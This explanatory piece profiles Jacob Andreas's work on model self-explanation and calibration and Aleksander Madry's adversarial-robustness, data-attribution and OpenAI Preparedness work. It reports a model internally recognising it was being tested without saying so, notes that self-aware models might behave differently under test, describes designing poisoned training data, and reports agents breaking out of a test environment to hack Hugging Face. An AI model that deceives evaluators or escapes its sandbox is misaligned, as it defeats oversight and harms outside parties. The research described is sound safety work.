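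In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Belinda Li, Zifan Carl Guo and Andreas studied how models keep track of state by training them to follow a series of shuffles and report the final order of the objects. The models learned one of two methods. The first merges neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merges the results, so eight shuffles take three rounds instead of eight steps. The second starts by counting swaps. Each swap of two objects changes the order from "even" to "odd" or back, so the count rules out half of the 120 possible orders of five objects. Merging then identifies the correct order among the rest. The methods differed in how well they worked on new cases, and the researchers could steer a model towards either one by training it on a suitable task first. A probe for the final order could succeed with either method, so its success would not show which one the model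 uses.

### Automating the explanation

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. MILAN, which Evan Hernandez, Andreas and colleagues presented in 2022, starts from a single neuron in an image-recognition network and produces a description of it in words. MIT News covered it as a way to generate such descriptions automatically. MILAN collects the image regions that activate the neuron most and searches for the description d with the highest value of

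log p(d | regions) − log p(d)

The first term favours descriptions that fit the regions. The second penalises common descriptions, so "dog's ear" can score higher than "object". The researchers used MILAN to find neurons that still responded to faces in networks trained on pictures with the faces blurred. They also made a classifier more robust by switching off neurons that responded to misleading text in its images.

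MILAN's descriptions rest on correlation. If dogs always appear on grass, the images cannot show whether a neuron detects dogs or grass. MAIA (2024), by Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues including Andreas, can test this by experiment. It is an agent built on a model that handles both images and text, and it can generate a picture, remove the grass, measure the neuron's response and revise its guess. Its descriptions were about as good as those of human experimenters, but it tended to find support for its first guess, so a person still had to check its work.

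Both systems are now dated because they studied image networks, largely one neuron at a time. Later tools explain whole activations of language models. For *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to turn an activation into text and a second to rebuild the activation from that text. A better reconstruction implies that the text contains more information about the activation. Their company, Anthropic, used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings by other methods.

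### Training a model to explain itself

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used interpretability tools to produce tens of thousands of correct explanations, then trained models to give them directly. Andreas's group did this work with Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. The models learned to answer three kinds of question.

- What inputs activate a given internal feature? The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many directions, each of which ideally has one recognisable meaning. The model under study, Llama-3.1-8B, has about 131,000 of them per layer, and a public database called Neuronpedia supplied the descriptions. The researchers inserted the feature's numbers into the prompt where a word would normally go.
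- How would the output change if someone replaced part of the internal state? Given "Paris is the capital of", a model should answer "France". Copying in activations from the same sentence about Rome may change that to "Italy".
- How would the answer change without a particular part of the input? Here the researchers added a hint, such as "Hint: A", to multiple-choice questions from a standard test. They chose the examples so that the hint changed the answer about half the time.

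For the first kind, a language model graded each description against the reference, and its grades matched people's about 81% of the time. For the other two, an answer counted only if it included both whether the output would change and what the output would be.

| Question | Model under study | Trained on itself | Another model, trained | Itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What activates a feature | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
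| Effect of changing the internal state | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.0 |
| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.9 |

Training matters most on this task. Without it, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, but the answer actually changed about half the time. Self-explanation also needed little data. With 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the full set, Llama reached 71% of its final score on the first task. Qwen reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

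Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to "privileged access", meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations better than another model can. Their feature results suggest that the advantage depends on similarity to the target model. Two close relatives of the target, Llama-3-8B and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, scored as high as the target, at 77.0 and 77.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first taught it to translate the target's activations into its own.

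Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this pattern follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own system of activations and any other model has to learn a translation. The 70B result supports their objection. But it doesn't explain why Qwen had its largest lead on the hint questions, which are entirely in words and need no translation. A simpler explanation for that lead is that Qwen can work out what it would answer without the hint and report that, while Llama has to guess Qwen's mistakes. Such reports would still be useful to an auditor, but they would reveal little about the mechanism behind the answer.

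The experiment also did not strictly test self-explanation, because the researchers trained a copy of the model to explain the frozen original. Training changes the copy's behaviour, so its explanations might describe the original rather than itself. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that a model's explanations can instead follow its new behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty that kept its ordinary answers close to the original's, but its behaviour still changed a little. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations fitted the new behaviour better 79% of the time on hinted questions, 82% on moral judgements of stories from Reddit, and 63% on whether it would refuse a request. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original behaviour better.

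When Guo and colleagues swapped activations inside the trained model, its answers and explanations changed together, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Qwen also learned to describe itself from explanations of Llama's behaviour, although the two models behaved alike in only 53% of cases and Qwen's accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Developers might therefore be able to reuse one set of explanations as they keep training a model.

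The method is limited for safety work because a model that refuses nearly every harmful request can learn to say "my answer would not change" every time and nearly always be correct. The failures auditors care most about are rare, so they provide the fewest useful training examples.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to report one particular fact about itself, its chance of being right. Standard training for reasoning gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so models learn to guess, and they tend to become overconfident. Damani and his colleagues, who include Andreas, added a calibration term:

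reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here q is the confidence the model states, and correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at q = 0.9 but only −0.01 at q = 0.1. A right answer scores 0.99 at q = 0.9 and 0.19 at q = 0.1.

If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model scores highest by stating q = p, which makes the second term zero. The remaining p² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward also favors the model's best answer.

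Some other scoring rules that reward honest confidence lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has an even chance of being right and is honestly reported at 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A wrong answer reported at 0% confidence earns 0, so the model would score higher by answering wrong on purpose.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked evidence it needed. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group. An error of 0.37 means the two differed by 37 percentage points on average.

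| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other question sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Standard reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Standard reward plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with calibration term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In a second experiment, on mathematics, the new reward cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the conventionally trained model to think about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

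An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers. The method also requires known correct answers, which are available for trivia and mathematics but not for whether a long plan is safe.

### When to trust a self-report

In *Position*, a paper from Andreas's group, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat explanation and calibration as forms of self-consistency, in which a model's description of itself has to match its behaviour across many inputs. Testers can then check the description against behaviour as well as judging how plausible it sounds. If a model's self-description is that it would refuse one request and grant another, testers can send both and compare the responses with the description.

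Consistency alone is a weak standard. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could meet it by being too cautious to contradict itself, and they cite work in which consistency training made models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. To be trustworthy, a model's report about itself should also depend on the process it describes. Researchers can test this by changing the process and checking whether the report changes too. *Introspective Coupling* includes one such test. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses another, in which models report simple internal signals whose causal path to the answer is easy to verify.

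Models' explanations of themselves are hardest to trust when the model may be deceptive. Andreas's group trained its models on behaviour that researchers could already measure, and the models had no evident reason to hide it. Guo and colleagues leave open whether explanations would stay faithful in a model that had learned to deceive. Until someone tests this, auditors can use a model's self-reports to decide what to investigate, but not to rule out deception.

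The group also has not tested these methods on frontier models. Most of its models had seven or eight billion parameters, and outsiders cannot inspect or edit the activations of the strongest commercial systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran experiments in which researchers plant a concept in a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. He found the results "fairly messy" and thought that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection in open models. He thinks companies now have to show that their own models are different.

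Even the most advanced models do poorly on simple questions about themselves. In quick tests that Variengien (2026) reported in *LLMs don't know who they are*, published in December, leading models could name their family but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own capabilities. He did not train the models to describe themselves, so his results don't show how much such training would help.

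Andreas is not known for a position on existential risk. His October 2025 talk at Harvard, listed on the Berkman Klein Center's *Jacob Andreas* page, was about belief, uncertainty and truth in language models. He and his co-authors discuss two dangers in the 2025 paper on self-explanation. People may rely too heavily on a model's account of itself, so Li and colleagues want more rigorous methods to check such accounts when the stakes are high. A model that understands itself better may also be better at deception, for instance by behaving differently in tests than in use.

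## Aleksander Madry: robust machine learning at MIT and safety work at OpenAI

Aleksander Madry, whose papers spell his name Mądry, is a professor of computing at MIT and leads a CSAIL group that works on making machine learning reliable. He took leave in 2023 to join OpenAI, where he ran the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and he kept publishing with his MIT students through 2025. His best-known research is about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model get them wrong.

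### Training against the worst case

A classifier with two inputs can show the problem. Suppose it multiplies the first input by 1 and the second by −2, adds the results, and chooses the positive class if the score is above zero and the negative class if it is below. The input (0.5, −0.1) belongs to the positive class, and the classifier labels it correctly with a score of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.3 will lower the first and raise the second, giving (0.2, 0.2). This reduces the score by 0.3 × (1 + 2) = 0.9, to −0.2, so the classifier chooses the wrong class.

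In general, the attacker can lower the score by the size of the allowed change times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum grows with the number of inputs. A colour photo of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so changes too faint to see can add up to a large change in the score.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the defence as a min-max problem:

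min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ is the model's weights, x is an input, y is its correct label and L is the loss, a measure of error. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner part finds the most damaging allowed change to each input, and the outer part chooses weights that keep the average loss low under those changes. In the two-input example, the weights (1, 0) do better than (1, −2). They give a score of only 0.5 on the original input, but the attacker can't push it below 0.2. The second input carries some information, but its value of −0.1 is so close to zero that an attacker can easily reverse its sign.

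A deep network has no such simple formula for the worst change, so the researchers searched for it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts at a random point within the allowed range. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has left the allowed range. After several repetitions, the network trains on the altered images with their correct labels. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, training used seven steps of size 2 and let each pixel change by at most 8 in total, on a scale from 0 to 255.

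The search could in principle get stuck on a weak attack and make a model seem more robust than it was. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

| Images | Allowed change per pixel | Standard training, normal images | Adversarial training, normal images | Adversarial training, strongest attack |
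|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 30% of the full range | 99.2% | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels out of 255 | 95.2% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

After standard training, the MNIST network's accuracy fell to 6.4% under a single-step attack. When that attack could make large changes to the images, training against it taught the network to handle those particular images, but the network still failed against PGD. Network size also mattered, since small networks that could learn the normal task sometimes assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD.

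Mądry and colleagues described their approach as giving a security guarantee, which is true of the min-max problem but not of the trained networks. A low worst-case loss would rule out every allowed attack, but PGD shows only the worst loss it found. The conjecture has still held up well. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack, which lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only to about 44%. Many other defences of the period failed against better attacks.

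Their hope that robust networks were "within current reach" was too optimistic. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% on CIFAR-10 under the same limit of 8, using far more computation and artificially generated training images. By then, accuracy on unaltered images was close to 100%. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling, and estimated that people would also score about 90%, because some altered images no longer show what their labels describe.

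The approach also requires someone to define S in advance. A limit on how much each pixel can change is easy to state, but a real attacker can rotate an object or put a sticker on it. Defining S is even harder for language models, because a user can rephrase a forbidden request in endless ways and no simple measure of distance covers them all.

### Why adversarial examples exist

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), with Madry as senior author, attributed adversarial examples to the data itself. Many researchers had treated them as a defect of the training process or an accident of limited data. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With the label y written as +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if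 the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. The second input of the two-input classifier was useful but not robust.

To test whether real images contain such features, the researchers built a training set whose labels looked wrong to people. They took a photo of a dog, for example, and picked another class at random, such as cat. They then altered the photo very slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on the altered photos and tested it on normal photos with correct labels.

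| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The network had never seen a correctly labelled cat, so whatever it learned about cats came from the faint alterations, and it worked on real cats. In the training set for the last row, every dog might be labelled "cat", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs cats and score below chance. The network trained on that set scored 43.7%.

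In a second experiment, the researchers instead rebuilt each training image to keep only the features an adversarially trained network used. Standard training on these images, without adversarial examples, produced a fairly robust network. The theory also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both will have picked up similar fragile features from similar data. Among five network designs, those that learned more from the altered photos were also fooled more often by transferred attacks.

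Preetum Nakkiran objected that some adversarial examples are bugs. He constructed alterations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a new network could learn nothing useful from them. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that their results never excluded other causes, and that useful but fragile features are enough to keep models vulnerable unless training discourages models from using them. Their reply is fair, but it means the paper's title is too strong.

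Gabriel Goh raised a different problem, that the alterations might leak some robust features into the randomly relabelled set, and he found that a network could get a small part of its accuracy from them. The results from the set with fixed wrong labels largely resolve this concern, because the robust features in that set point to the wrong class and would lower the score.

The essay *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that these features are more than noise in one training set. It suggests that people may miss them because human perception is duller or cannot take in patterns spread across a whole image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as a rival cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions overlap and small changes to several features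 can disturb another. Much of the problem would then lie in the network rather than the data.

The choice between these explanations matters for interpretability research because, if a model relies on patterns that people cannot perceive, a description of it in familiar terms such as ears and tails must leave out part of what it does. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that researchers would have to change how models are trained to get explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people. This is a problem for tools like MILAN that describe neurons in words, at least for image networks trained in the standard way.

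### Tracing behaviour back to training data

The lab moved from blaming the data in general to data attribution, which means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given output. The direct method is to remove an example and train the model again, but nobody can do that for every example in a large dataset.

In *Datamodels* (2022), Andrew Ilyas, Sung Min Park, Madry and others trained hundreds of thousands of small networks, each on a random part of the training set. For one chosen test image, they recorded how strongly each network favoured the correct class over its closest rival, a quantity called the margin. They then fitted a linear formula:

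predicted margin = b + the sum of wᵢ over every example i in the training subset

The weight wᵢ is the estimated contribution of training example i. Suppose a photo of a boat has a margin of 1.2 with the full training set, and eight near-copies of the photo in that set each contribute 0.2. Without them, the formula predicts a margin of 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, so the network should misclassify the photo. This simple formula predicted the behaviour of newly trained networks surprisingly well. For many CIFAR-10 test images, removing a few hundred of the 50,000 training images was enough to change the network's answer.

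Training that many networks is out of the question for a large model. TRAK, which Park, Madry and colleagues published in 2023, needs only a handful. It treats the trained model as if its output were a linear function of small changes to its weights. Each example then has a gradient, a list of how the output would change with each weight, and TRAK compresses the millions of numbers in it to a few thousand by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar two gradients are. The influence of training example i on the output for x is then approximately

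φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

where φ(x) and φᵢ are the compressed gradients, Φ contains those of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer for example i. The middle term divides the credit among similar examples. The last one makes an example count for little if the model already finds it easy. TRAK averages the result over several trained models, since a single training run is partly a matter of luck.

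The linear approximation reduces accuracy. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, who also co-wrote the features paper, reported that existing methods' estimates often correlated only weakly with the results of retraining a large model. Their method tracks each example's effect through every step of training, and its predictions came close to the best possible. It has to repeat a compute-intensive calculation for each output it explains, so it is better suited to investigating a few important outputs than to routine use.

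The same calculation can also improve training. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas, Madry and colleagues (2025) used it to select better training data and set learning rates. They also used it to design poisoned data that reduced a model's accuracy about ten times as much as earlier attacks did. The same method can help defenders find and remove harmful training examples.

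Madry's students have also applied attribution to the text a user supplies. ContextCite (2024) deletes random sentences from a document, measures how the probability of the model's answer changes, and fits a linear formula much like a datamodel. A 2025 successor, AT2, avoids most of the deletions by learning to predict their effects from the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. Both methods can show a reader which sentence an answer depends on, but not whether that sentence is true.

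### Preparedness at OpenAI

In March 2023, Madry told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that AI was at an inflection point and that government should not leave its future to big technology firms. He described a supply chain in which many products depend on a few large models that only a few organisations can afford to build. He joined OpenAI, one of those organisations, later that year.

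OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, led by Madry, in October 2023. NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes a biography of Madry that describes the team's task as "tracking, evaluating, forecasting, and helping protect against catastrophic risks". Weeks later, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Madry and the researcher Jakub Pachocki resigned. Both returned when Altman did.

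The team's main product was the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. The first version, from December 2023, covered four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Testers rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each. In cybersecurity, for example, a critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower in every category after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if it rated high or lower.

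Setting limits before a model reaches them is better than deciding case by case, because outsiders can then hold the company to them. But OpenAI runs the tests, decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and can rewrite the rules. In April 2025, it dropped persuasion as a tracked category and reduced the four levels to two, high and critical.

By then Madry no longer ran the team. OpenAI still listed him as Head of Preparedness in May 2024, when it put him on its new Safety and Security Committee, but two months later it moved him to research on reasoning. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, reported that OpenAI spoke of a "bigger role" but that the job looked much less prominent than his old one. Altman called it a very important research project, according to Reuters (2024), and said that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would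 take over Preparedness in the meantime. Some 2026 accounts, including AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, wrongly place the move "last summer".

In a December article on OpenAI's search for another head of Preparedness, Fortune (2025) described safety as a related part of Madry's new job. On 21 May 2026, Madry announced that he was leaving OpenAI to work on the economic effects of AI.

### The 2026 incidents and his return

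That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described this and other recent hacks as accidents in the testing of experimental models.

The Preparedness Framework's limits on release could not have prevented an accident with unreleased models. In August OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, adds that a model called Astra had come close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that new monitoring would add about 20% to computing costs. Revising the limits just as a model approached them invites suspicion, but OpenAI also had a good reason to do it, since the old rules paid too little attention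 to what can go wrong before release.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Whether a team by that name still exists matters less than whether someone independent of the product teams can delay a model, which the denial does not settle.

Madry announced in October that he was returning to OpenAI, five months after leaving. Duran San Juan (2026) reports in *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* that he said his time away had turned out to be more like a sabbatical. When he left, he had thought that making AI more useful to people mattered most. Since then, he wrote, AI progress had entered a different regime, in which the safety of increasingly capable systems had to become a central priority.

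He now works with Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had asked him to return. Pachocki has become more cautious. In September he said that AI laboratories might need to slow down as the automation of research advances and monitoring becomes less reliable, according to *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026). Pachocki wants Madry to work on the pace and implications of progress and on how they should shape the company's strategy, Duran San Juan reports. Altman wrote that the safety challenges on the way to superintelligence were immense and thanked Madry for agreeing to take them on. As Pachocki describes it, the role gives Madry a say in how fast OpenAI moves, which is a broader question than whether one model passes its tests. But if he can only advise, he is in a weaker position than he was as head of Preparedness, when he had published thresholds to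 point to.
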